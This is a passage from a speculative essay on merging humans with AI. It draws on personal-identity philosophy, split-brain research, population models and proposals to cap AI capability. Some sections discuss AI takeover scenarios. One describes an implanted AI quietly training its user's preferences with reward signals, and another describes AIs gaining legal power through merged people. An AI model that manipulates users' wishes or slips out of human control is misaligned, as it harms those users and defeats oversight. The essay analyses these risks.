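Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that rewiring every section of a brain would leave it "unclear in what sense it's still your brain at all". He did not take the point further, but it matters to both arguments. If the person does not survive the rewiring, nobody has merged with an AI, and P1 is still true. The argument from emulation has a similar problem, because an emulated person may be only a copy. Copies that connected to AIs would still blur the line between humans and AI, since they would remember human childhoods and probably call themselves human. But the people they were copied from would have died without merging with an AI.

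Altman wanted a merge so that humans would not fade away, but if no one who merged survived, merging would itself be a way for humans to fade away.

### What makes someone the same person

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes similarity from identity in *The Unimportance of Identity*. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a white ball painted red is still the same ball. Survival is normally a matter of identity. A patient facing brain surgery wants to know whether they will wake up, and would take little comfort in hearing that somebody very like them will.

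On the brain account, a person lasts as long as their living brain does. Some philosophers say the same of the whole body. On the psychological account, a person lasts as long as somebody inherits their memories, beliefs, preferences and ability to reason in the right way. Most philosophers who have written about the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of the psychological account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. But support was lower in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited in Chalmers (2014), *Mind Uploading*, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological account and 17 per cent a biological one. In the same survey, 38 per cent thought a traveller would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact duplicate elsewhere, and 31 per cent thought the traveller would die.

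Parfit thinks both camps put too much weight on the question. He imagines a range of operations that replace different proportions of his cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replace none, he wakes up, and if they replace all of them, perhaps only a replica does. For there always to be a yes-or-no answer to whether he survives, there would have to be a point between these cases at which a few extra cells made the difference between life and death. Nobody could ever find that point, because everyone who woke up would believe they were Parfit.

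Parfit concludes that in some of these cases the question has no answer, and that there is no further fact to discover. Someone who has seen every tree on a hill learns nothing more about the hill when told that the trees count as a copse. Similarly, once we know how much of a person's body and mind has continued, we know everything that happened. Parfit thinks we should care chiefly about psychological continuity, which comes in degrees.

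The table applies these views to three possible mergers.

| View | An implant adds a skill | Chips gradually replace every neuron | Engineers emulate a brain, then expand it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain account | The person survives | The person dies, at no obvious moment | The person dies in the scan |
| Psychological account | The person survives | The person survives if the chips do what the neurons did | The person may survive the scan, and survives the expansion if enough of their mind carries over |
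| Parfit's view | Almost nothing that matters is lost | Little that matters is lost | It depends on how much carries over, and there may be no yes-or-no answer |

A person would clearly survive getting an implant, since learning French also changes the brain and nobody thinks that ends a person's existence. With gradual replacement, defenders of the brain account have to explain why chips are worse than the brain's own renewal, since living neurons constantly replace their molecules. They can answer that renewal leaves a living brain in place, while replacement with chips eventually does not. Those who think survival depends on the whole body might even say that the person survives the replacement, because the heart and lungs keep working.

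The hardest case is the expanded emulation, in which the original mind would make up about a thousandth of the result. Growing up also leaves a person with far more knowledge and quite different wishes, and we don't think of it as the death of the child. But growing up takes about twenty years, with each day's wishes developing from those of the day before, whereas an emulation might change as much overnight.

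### Schneider's argument that merging may be fatal

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves radically may end their lives without knowing it. She mainly criticizes patternism, the version of the psychological account that she attributes to Kurzweil and many other supporters of merger. It holds that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain, so they survive wherever the pattern does.

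Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition, pays a company to scan his brain and load the result into an android. He expects to wake up as the android. Instead he climbs out of the scanner, still ill, while the android lives his life. Both have his pattern, but they are two people and Jake is only one, so the pattern alone cannot make someone Jake. Schneider suggests adding the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Only the man in the scanner meets it. But anyone who accepts this condition also has to accept that uploading kills the person being uploaded.

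A defender of uploading can reply that the trouble comes from having two candidates for being Jake. If the scan had destroyed his brain, the android would have been the only one. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, but this has the odd result that Jake's survival depends on whether a technician destroys the original. Parfit's reply is better. If continuity matters rather than identity, the scan gives Jake two continuations, the man and the android.

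Schneider's duplication argument is strong against scanning but much weaker against merging inside the skull. A person who gets a brain implant, or whose neurons are replaced by chips one at a time, has no double and stays on a continuous path. Here she worries instead that too many changes would turn the person into somebody else. In the abstract of *Future Minds*, she writes that radical enhancement "does not really enhance you". That may be true of some enhancements, but the claim provides no way to tell how many changes are too many.

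*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's work to argue against supporters of merger. They think they could become posthuman because they believe a person is a pattern, and they want to because they care about surviving. But Parfit argues that survival in the ordinary sense matters only if that view of persons is wrong. So if they are right about what a person is, they lose their reason to become posthuman. This conclusion goes too far, because people who stop caring about identity can still care about what becomes of their memories and projects. They could want an enhanced successor much as parents want their children to do well, though probably with more self-interest.

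### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

David Chalmers, who also co-wrote the paper on the extended mind, imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man called Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months no living brain is left. Chalmers argues:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If that is true of every month, the Dave at the end is the same person as the Dave at the beginning.
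3. So Dave survives.

Anyone who rejects step 1 has to say that one small replacement kills the patient. If 1 per cent seems too much, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time, and people constantly lose single neurons without dying.

Chalmers uses the same procedure to argue that Dave would stay conscious. If Dave's consciousness vanished, it would have to disappear all at once when a single tiny part changed, or fade while he went on insisting that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Schneider takes more seriously the possibility that consciousness would vanish, and warns that chips might leave a "zombie" that behaves normally but feels nothing. Dave's testimony couldn't show whether he was still conscious, because the circuits would make him say he was either way.

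One reply to the argument about survival compares it to the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but taking enough grains does not. Perhaps Dave likewise survives to a slightly smaller degree each month. Chalmers answers that ordinary renewal might then be slowly killing all of us. That answer works against someone who thinks any change of material reduces survival, but not against a defender of the brain account, who objects only to the loss of living tissue.

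Chalmers then speeds the process up, from months to hours, minutes and seconds, until the replacement is instant. No increase in speed obviously makes the difference between life and death, which suggests that a destructive scan might preserve Dave as well. Wiley and Koene (2015) also conclude that gradual replacement and scanning are equivalent for identity. But if they are equivalent, doubts about scanning also apply to gradual replacement. If a scan left the living Dave unharmed, few people would say that the program was Dave, and it is hard to see how killing him would turn the program into him. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a person could be uploaded only if a mind were something abstract, like the text of a novel, and that there could then be many instances of one person, just as there are many copies of a book. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would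 survive gradual replacement but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

His argument also depends on the circuits not changing how Dave thinks, whereas people would merge with an AI in order to think differently. Chalmers believes that a person could survive a complete overhaul of their mind if each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. But Parfit describes a second range of operations, in which the new cells are less and less like his own, until the person who wakes up is a replica of Greta Garbo. He presents these as alternatives, but surgeons could perform them in sequence on one person. Each stage would meet Chalmers's condition, and the result would still be a replica of Garbo. Gradual change is therefore not enough for survival, and some of the original person must remain at the end.

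E3, the premise that many emulated people would connect, depends more on whether people believe they would survive than on whether they would. Chalmers expects most people to stop thinking of the procedure as death once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did. If he is right, a merger might become popular even if it were fatal.

### Two minds becoming one

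If an AI had a mind of its own, joining it to a person could mean joining two minds. The neuroscientist Christof Koch described an extreme version of this to the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor in a conversation published by Mind Matters (2025). Koch said that if enough fibres connected their brains, both men would abruptly disappear, leaving one consciousness with two mouths and four legs.

Nobody has joined two adult brains like this, but surgeons have done the reverse in people with epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the fibres that connect the brain's two halves. In experiments, these split-brain patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on their left, which only the right half of the brain sees, but they picked out the matching object with their left hand. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a patient who held up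 two fingers on her right hand to show how many seizures she had had, and whose left hand then forced them down.

Split-brain patients behave normally in everyday life and report feeling unchanged by the operation. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, reviewed the evidence and found that perception is largely divided while control of action often seems unified. They concluded that nobody can yet say whether these patients have one consciousness or two. Researchers still disagree, and *Visual integration across fixation* argues that the conscious mind stays whole and only automatic processing divides.

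Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, studied how much connection the two halves of the brain need. Three of their patients had lost the whole corpus callosum, while the fourth, BT, had kept about a centimetre at the back. When an experimenter touched a finger on one of BT's hands, he could show the matching place on the other hand in all ten attempts. The other three patients managed it in 7 of 41 attempts, though they did well when they could answer with the hand that had been touched. BT also passed every other test, although Bekir and colleagues had expected the surviving fibres to carry only vision. They suggest that a small connection may be enough once it passes a threshold, and that BT's brain may have adapted over six years.

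This gives some support to Koch's idea of a threshold and suggests that a link much smaller than the full bundle could still make two halves act as one. But BT's brain had been a single brain all his life, and keeping a mind together may take far less connection than making one out of two.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are the nearest thing to a test of the other direction. They are joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay sensory signals. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects what was known about them. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana could report what Krista's eyes saw. Krista could taste what Tatiana was eating, and tried to stop her from eating ketchup, which Tatiana liked and Krista did not. Each could move some of the other's limbs. They said they talked to each other in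 their heads.

The twins were still two people by every ordinary sign. They had different personalities, they quarrelled, and one could sleep while the other was awake. When Tatiana hurt herself sledging, Krista said she had felt it but that it had not hurt. Cochrane argues that the twins probably share some experiences outright, so that one pain belongs to both, but he admits that no practical test could distinguish this from two matching pains. The evidence is thin. It comes from documentaries, newspaper reports and the family, and as of 2020 no scientific journal had published a thorough first-hand study.

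Koch could say that the twins' connection is below his threshold, but they are still evidence that two minds can share a great deal without either of them ending. If a larger connection did produce a single mind, the two original people could not both be strictly identical to the resulting person, and if they contributed equally, there would be no reason to say that either of them was. On Parfit's view, each could still have much of what matters in survival, as long as their memories and aims lived on.

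### Who would decide

Parfit imagined a new body containing half of one person's brain and half of another's, and wondered whether one person's opinions would prevail or the two would compromise. A merger between a person and a powerful AI would be more lopsided, because the AI might do nearly all the thinking.

That alone would not put the AI in charge. A shipowner who chooses the port is still in charge, even if the captain decides everything else. In the same sense, the person would be in charge if their aims determined what the combined system did. But an AI connected to the person's brain might also decide which aims occur to them and how attractive each one seems, which a captain cannot do to a shipowner.

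Asking the person whether they or the AI was in charge would not settle the question. One of Bekir and colleagues' patients, TJ, could not copy a simple pattern of blocks with her right hand and said that something was wrong with her eyes. Her left hand then copied most of the patterns easily. The half of her brain that could speak did not know why it had failed, and she gave a wrong explanation, apparently in good faith. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that patients with a wayward hand also tend to describe an annoying limb, not a second person in control. Someone whose AI was making their decisions might likewise feel that they had made those decisions themselves.

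A better test would be to disconnect the person for a while and ask whether they still endorsed the choices they had made while connected. The test would be imperfect, because they might have forgotten reasons they could follow only with the AI's help.

### Whether a device could change what its user wants

A device that only records from the brain can influence its user no more directly than a screen can. One that also stimulates the brain could do so more directly. Deep brain stimulation sometimes alters patients' moods or makes them more impulsive. The Hogan twins' mother said that when one girl became angry, the other automatically did too, so feelings may be able to pass between directly connected brains. The twins still had different tastes, though, including whether they liked ketchup.

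No existing device could install a particular wish, such as wanting to vote for a certain party. But an AI that could give its user a faint feeling of satisfaction after some choices and not others might gradually train the user's preferences, even if nobody knew how the brain stores them. Experimenters have known since the 1950s that rats will press a lever again and again for a pulse of current in the right part of the brain. Advertisers also try to shape preferences, but people can see an advertisement and argue with it, whereas a wish that arrived through an implant would seem to be their own.

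Emulated people would be more exposed, because whoever ran the computer could adjust any synapse. But they could also defend themselves better, by saving a copy of themselves before the connection and having someone they trusted compare it with the current version. Running the saved copy, though, might mean creating another person.

Losing control in this way is different from dying. Suppose a device erased all of Charlie's memories and wishes and replaced them with those of Guy Fawkes. On the psychological account, Charlie would no longer exist, while on the brain account he would still be alive, but with someone else's wishes. If the device left his memories alone and changed only what he wanted from his government, he would survive on either account, but the change would still be quite bad.

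### Which grades of merger threaten survival

The person would survive reliance and bodily incorporation on every account, since the brain and the mind both continue. The person would also survive implantation, unless the implant replaced so much living tissue that, on the brain account, the brain was no longer the same one. The danger in shared thinking is losing the device. If Clark and Chalmers are right that a notebook can hold part of someone's mind, a company could destroy part of its customers' minds by shutting down an AI they think with.

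The accounts disagree most about mergers that produce a single mind. On the brain account, a person with an exocortex survives as long as the living brain keeps working, even if it contributes and decides almost nothing. On the psychological account, the same person may be gone if the AI's aims have crowded out their own. Parfit would ask how much of them was left. An emulated person can survive the scan and a careful expansion on the psychological account, but on the brain account they were already dead before any merger with AI.

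Someone who could not choose between these accounts would do best to keep their living brain, add to it slowly and make sure they could disconnect. Engineers have made the least progress towards a single mind by this route. Emulation is the easier route, but it requires people either to risk their lives on the psychological account being true or to agree with Parfit that survival is not what matters.

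## Whether humans could stay separate from AI for long

Some people would avoid merging because they feared dying in the process, and others would not want to merge at all. This is consistent with the argument from emulation, because E3 is only the claim that many emulated people would connect to AIs, and E4 is the claim that the separation between humans and AI would then not last. But the separation could end in several ways, and unmodified humans would fare much worse in some of them than in others.

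### Four ways for separation to fail

| Outcome | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Some people merge | Connection is possible (E1 and E2, or a very good implant), and a few people want it |
| The line between humans and AI blurs | Many people connect (E3), and to different degrees |
| No unmodified humans remain | Everybody converts, or those who refuse die out |
| Unmodified humans remain but lose power or safety | Something far more capable than they are stops respecting their interests |

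Even Alexander expects some people to merge with AI eventually. That would not end the separation between humans and AI, just as a few amphibious vehicles have not ended the difference between cars and boats.

The argument from emulation best supports the claim that the line between humans and AIs would blur. If millions of emulated people connected to AIs, some slightly and some almost completely, nobody could classify every mind as either human or AI. But unmodified humans and AIs could still be clearly distinct, even with many minds in between. E4 is therefore true if "separation" means that everyone is plainly either a human or an AI. It does not follow that unmodified humans would be gone or in danger.

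Unmodified humans would disappear only if "many" in E3 became "all", or if the people who refused left no descendants. None of the four premises implies either. The loss of power or safety that Musk and Altman fear doesn't depend on E1, E2 or E3, because an AI could push humans aside even if nobody had connected to it.

### The pressure to connect

In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, D. Scott Phoenix gives an evolutionary argument for merging. About two billion years ago, bacteria that had evolved photosynthesis released so much oxygen that they caused a mass extinction. Other cells merged, which produced mitochondria and eventually animals and plants. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes him as calling the merger of humans and AI "the next major transition" of this kind. According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a summary of the talk, he thinks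 an AI that stays separate will keep getting smarter, faster and cheaper until it replaces people, so he urges them to "eat the AI". He argues that successful mergers leave descendants, while failed ones end in extinction.

But most microbes never merged, and they have descendants too. Bacteria are still far more numerous than animals, and relatives of the microbes that oxygen poisoned still live in mud and in our intestines, where there is little oxygen. Phoenix's example shows that a merger can produce something new and powerful, but also that unmerged organisms can last for two billion years, at least where the merged ones have no use for the space or need the unmerged ones alive.

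Phoenix's argument about competition is better. If a worker with an implant is twice as fast, colleagues may have to get one or lose their jobs. But this pressure would last only while merged workers outperformed both AIs and unmerged people. In contests that only people may enter, such as elections and university exams, they would only need to outperform unmerged people. A law that reserved some jobs for humans could even increase the pressure to merge, unless it also excluded merged people.

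Some obstacles to merging may also shrink. In September 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up developing a BCI whose users would snort nanoparticles, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). He said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. If the method worked, it would remove the need for surgery, which is one of the better explanations for why healthy people don't get brain implants.

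Individual choice makes separation hard to maintain even without much competition. Humans will stay unmodified only if nearly everyone keeps refusing to merge, generation after generation. People who want to merge don't have to persuade a majority. Some of the people affected also won't make the choice themselves. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment the children's intelligence.

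Even fewer emulated people would have to volunteer, because they could copy themselves. Given enough hardware, one who was happy to connect to an AI could become more than a million after 20 doublings, and every copy would start out equally happy to connect. E3 might then come true even if almost everyone else refused. The connection would still have to be useful, and the computers' owners would have to let the copies run.

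These changes would produce people who were neither purely human nor purely AI. Someone might have human parents and childhood memories but do most of their thinking with an AI. If only humans could legally own a weapons factory, a court would have to decide whether this person qualified. If the court allowed the ownership, an AI might in practice run the factory. Otherwise, the person would lose rights by accepting an enhancement, and other merged people would have a reason to oppose any rule that favoured the unmodified.

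### Merging in order to stay involved

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, came to the idea of merger by asking how a good outcome could last. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that things could go well for quite some time if the first very powerful AIs cared about sentient life, perhaps with a high income for everybody. But he said that governments and political structures change because each works for a while and then stops working.

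One way to make a good outcome last might be to give every person an AI that did their bidding. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for the owner's interests in politics and send back a short report for the owner to approve. Sutskever thought this would be fine if it could continue indefinitely, but he called it precarious because the owner would no longer be taking part. He believed one answer was for people to become part-AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", though he said twice that he didn't like it. A person would then understand whatever the AI understood and be fully involved in its situation.

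He claimed that without merging, people would gradually lose their part in running the world, though he did not predict that they would merge. This worry is reasonable. People already delegate a great deal, but someone who pays into a pension fund can at least complain to a regulator staffed by people who understand pensions. If only AIs understood what AIs were doing, no such regulator would exist.

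Neuralink++ would have to be an exocortex, since an implant that sent messages would only deliver the short report faster. Even with an exocortex, understanding a decision is different from being able to change it, just as a passenger who knew everything the pilot knew still couldn't fly the plane without access to the controls. The proposal also does nothing for people who stay unmodified, who would still receive short reports when their merged neighbours no longer needed them.

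Another argument for merger rules out the alternatives. If humans and AIs are enemies, one side will eventually win. If people keep AI as an obedient tool, those who let it set more of its own goals will do better than those who don't, and humans will gradually lose control. If people confine AI to giving advice, either it will be much less useful or they will follow its advice so often that it is effectively in charge. If AI rules kindly, nobody can make it stay kind. The only arrangement left is one in which humans and AI cannot do without each other, like a cell and its mitochondria. For example, large payments and weapon launches might require approval from several separate systems, each with human supervisors.

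This argument is weaker than it seems. Rule by AI is on the list because it would be bad for people, but that doesn't make it unstable, and it might last for a very long time. The joint arrangement also has the same weakness as the obedient tool, since a company that stopped waiting for human approval could act faster than its rivals. A capable AI might manage perfectly well without humans, whereas an animal would die without its mitochondria. Humans could also approve a payment without an implant, so this kind of arrangement wouldn't require anyone to merge physically with AI.

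### People who refuse

Alexander expects mergers to come too late to matter and to attract only a few rich eccentrics. He may be underestimating how many people would merge. AIs that could solve the technical problems could presumably also make the procedure cheap, and some people would want to merge for reasons other than competing with AI.

In a hopeful scenario on Astral Codex Ten, most humans do not join the AIs and cyborgs in space. They either stay on Earth or die out, "maybe because sexbots were more fun than real relationships". The explanation is a joke, but unmodified humans could disappear without anyone merging if they stopped having children. They could also survive even if many people merged, provided those who refused had large families.

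The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, have turned down useful technology for generations while growing quickly. Their population rose from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 by the mid-2020s, doubling roughly every 20 years, because they have many children and most of the children stay. They do accept some technology within limits. Many will accept a lift but not own a car, or will share a telephone in a shed but not have one in the house. A community like this might let an AI diagnose its members' illnesses and still forbid brain implants.

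A simple model shows how much such a group could matter. Suppose that 5 per cent of unmodified people convert each year, by merging or by becoming emulated, and that births otherwise balance deaths. After 50 years, the proportion left is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. Now suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to a group that never converts and grows by 3 per cent a year, slightly more slowly than the Amish have. After *t* years, the number of unmodified people, as a percentage of the number at the start, is

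*N* = 99 × 0.95ᵗ + 1 × 1.03ᵗ

This falls to about 10 per cent after 64 years and then rises. After about 156 years there are as many unmodified people as at the start, nearly all of them descended from the 1 per cent.

The table compares these two versions of the model with two others. Each figure is the number of unmodified people as a percentage of the starting number.

| Assumptions | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 150 years |
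|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone converts at 5% a year | 8 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Half convert at 9.5% a year and half at 0.5% | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| 1% never convert and grow by 3% a year; the rest convert at 5% | 12 | 20 | 84 |
| The same, except that the growing group also converts at 5% | 8 | 0.7 | 0.08 |

In the version with two halves, 5 per cent of people convert in the first year, as in the simplest version. But the keenest people soon convert, and those who remain are much more reluctant. A rapid start would therefore be poor evidence that everyone would convert.

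The last row shows how a refusing group could fail. If it would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year but loses 5 per cent of its members, it shrinks by about 2 per cent a year, even if its families are large. In the long run, the result depends mainly on whether at least one group can keep enough of its children.

A community of unmodified humans might find it harder to keep its members than the Amish do. A young person who leaves the Amish gains a car and a wider choice of jobs. Somebody who left an unmodified community might be offered uploading and a life without ageing, because software doesn't grow old. But a community that believed uploading was fatal would not be tempted, and arguments about personal identity will not prove it wrong any time soon.

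The model leaves out at least two important things, limits on population growth and differences in power. Growth of 3 per cent a year can't continue for long, since it would turn 80 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity today, into more than 500 billion within 300 years. A group that doubled about every 20 years would also be a tiny minority among emulated people who could double in an afternoon.

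The Amish have no army, and they keep their farms because American courts enforce their property rights. In 1972 the US Supreme Court also ruled that Wisconsin could not force them to send their children to high school. A group that refused to merge with AI would need the same tolerance from neighbours who might want its land for data centres, and whose technological lead over it would be much larger than other Americans' lead over the Amish.

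### Law and agreed limits

Governments could also try to keep humans and AI apart, or at least slow their merging. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 11 November 2025, the first global standard in the field. It covers devices from design to disposal but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. Smedley (2025) describes it as a set of safeguards to ensure that neurotechnology improves lives without compromising human rights.

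That purpose is compatible with merging. Neurotechnology might improve the life of a healthy adult who freely chose a safe implant from a company that protected their data. Good safeguards could make merging more popular by making the devices easier to trust. One country also could not maintain separation by itself, because decisions about neurotechnology in one country can easily affect others, as UNESCO points out. If one country banned enhancement, its citizens could travel to another, and an emulated person could move there as a file.

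Stricter laws have sometimes worked. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But those bans have never faced much demand, because hardly anybody wants a clone, whereas many people would like to be cleverer or live longer.

Rules for particular contests might achieve more than a general ban. Chess organisers forbid players to use engines during ordinary tournaments, so people can still compete without a computer even though computers play far better. Universities could set similar rules for exams, and legislatures for their members. An honest competitor would then gain nothing in the contest from an implant, and Phoenix's argument about competition would be weaker. The organisers would need to detect the devices, which would be easier with a metal implant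 than with nanoparticles.

A different approach is to limit the AIs. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even an AI with exactly the aims its makers intended might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman want the safeguards to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. In 2017, Altman had hoped that merging humans with AI would prevent a conflict between the two species. Keeping AI's abilities closer to people's could prevent the same conflict without a merger. Sutskever told Patel that a cap on the most powerful AI would address many of his concerns,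 though he wasn't sure how to impose one.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the proposal's first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They favour measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

The limits could also leave unmodified humans behind, because they are relative to people, and Altman and Brockman would let them loosen "as human capabilities grow". Suppose an AI may be at most twice as capable as the most capable person, and unmodified people reach 100 on some scale. AIs may then reach 200. If someone connects to an AI and reaches 180, AIs may reach 360. If connecting to one of these better AIs brings that person to 300, AIs may reach 600, six times the level of unmodified people,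 without anyone breaking the rule.

The agreement could prevent this by measuring AIs only against unmodified people. But merged people might object to a rule that didn't treat them as people, and after a few decades they might have enough votes to change it.

Any agreement would also have to last. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be below about 0.07 per cent, which few political institutions have managed. Countries can repair a broken agreement, as they have often done with treaties, but only if nothing irreversible happens first. A person who had merged with AI might be able to disconnect, but unmodified humans who had lost control to an AI might never regain it.

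### Emulated and biological people side by side

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson works out in detail how emulated and biological people might coexist. In his scenario, emulated people, or "ems," do nearly all the work. They can copy themselves as often as employers will pay for, so competition drives their wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Most are copies of fewer than about a thousand exceptionally productive humans. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a biological person, and the economy doubles every month or so.

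Biological humans can't compete with this and have to retire. They live away from the hot, crowded em cities on income from shares, property and other investments, which grow very fast along with the economy. People who have no assets, no insurance and no one to help them may starve. Hanson doesn't expect ems to rob humans, because doing so would endanger the laws and financial markets that also protect the ems' own property. He compares the humans to today's pensioners, who are often wealthy and not very strong, but whom younger workers generally leave alone.

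In this scenario, unmodified humans lose most of their power, but many remain safe and rich. That is a fairly good answer to the claim that a weaker group can't survive beside a stronger one. But it supports lasting separation less than it seems to, because Hanson thinks the age of em may last only a year or two by human clocks. A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, and the laws that protect pensioners would have to survive among ems for all that time.

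Hanson's assumptions also contradict much of the argument from emulation. He assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs, and that engineers can run and copy ems but make only small changes to how they think. If E2 were true and engineers could easily connect ems to capable AIs, his ems would not remain recognisably human for long. AIs that cost less to run might also take the ems' jobs, making them pensioners too.

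### Whether brain-computer interfaces are the cause

If BCIs and brain emulation both turned out to be impossible, humans could not merge with AI, and the line between them would stay sharp. But AIs could still become far more capable than people, and companies and armies that left decisions to AIs could defeat those that did not. Humans could lose their jobs first and their political influence later. Even AIs that cared about all sentient life might give human interests little weight because, as Patel pointed out to Sutskever, there could eventually be trillions of sentient AIs and comparatively few humans.

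Suppose instead that anyone could connect to an AI, but a reliable agreement kept AIs at about the level of a capable person. Many people might connect, and the line between humans and AI would blur. Those who didn't might be at a disadvantage in exams or job interviews, and some might connect under that pressure. But they would have no vastly superior neighbours to fear. The danger to unmodified humans comes mainly from AI's advantage over them, and BCIs affect that danger mostly by changing who shares the advantage.

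Merged people might remember being unmodified and have unmodified parents, so they might protect unmodified people better than an AI without those ties would. But they would also have passports, bank accounts and votes. If their AIs had shaped what they wanted, those AIs would have gained legal powers through them that no government had agreed to give.

BCIs are a less likely cause because they are developing more slowly than AI. Current implants let paralysed people type or talk, but more slowly than most people do without one, while AIs are already proving famous theorems. If this continues, AIs will be far ahead of unmodified people well before anyone can merge with one. Musk proposes BCIs as a remedy for a danger he expects whether or not anyone builds them, so banning them would not remove the danger.
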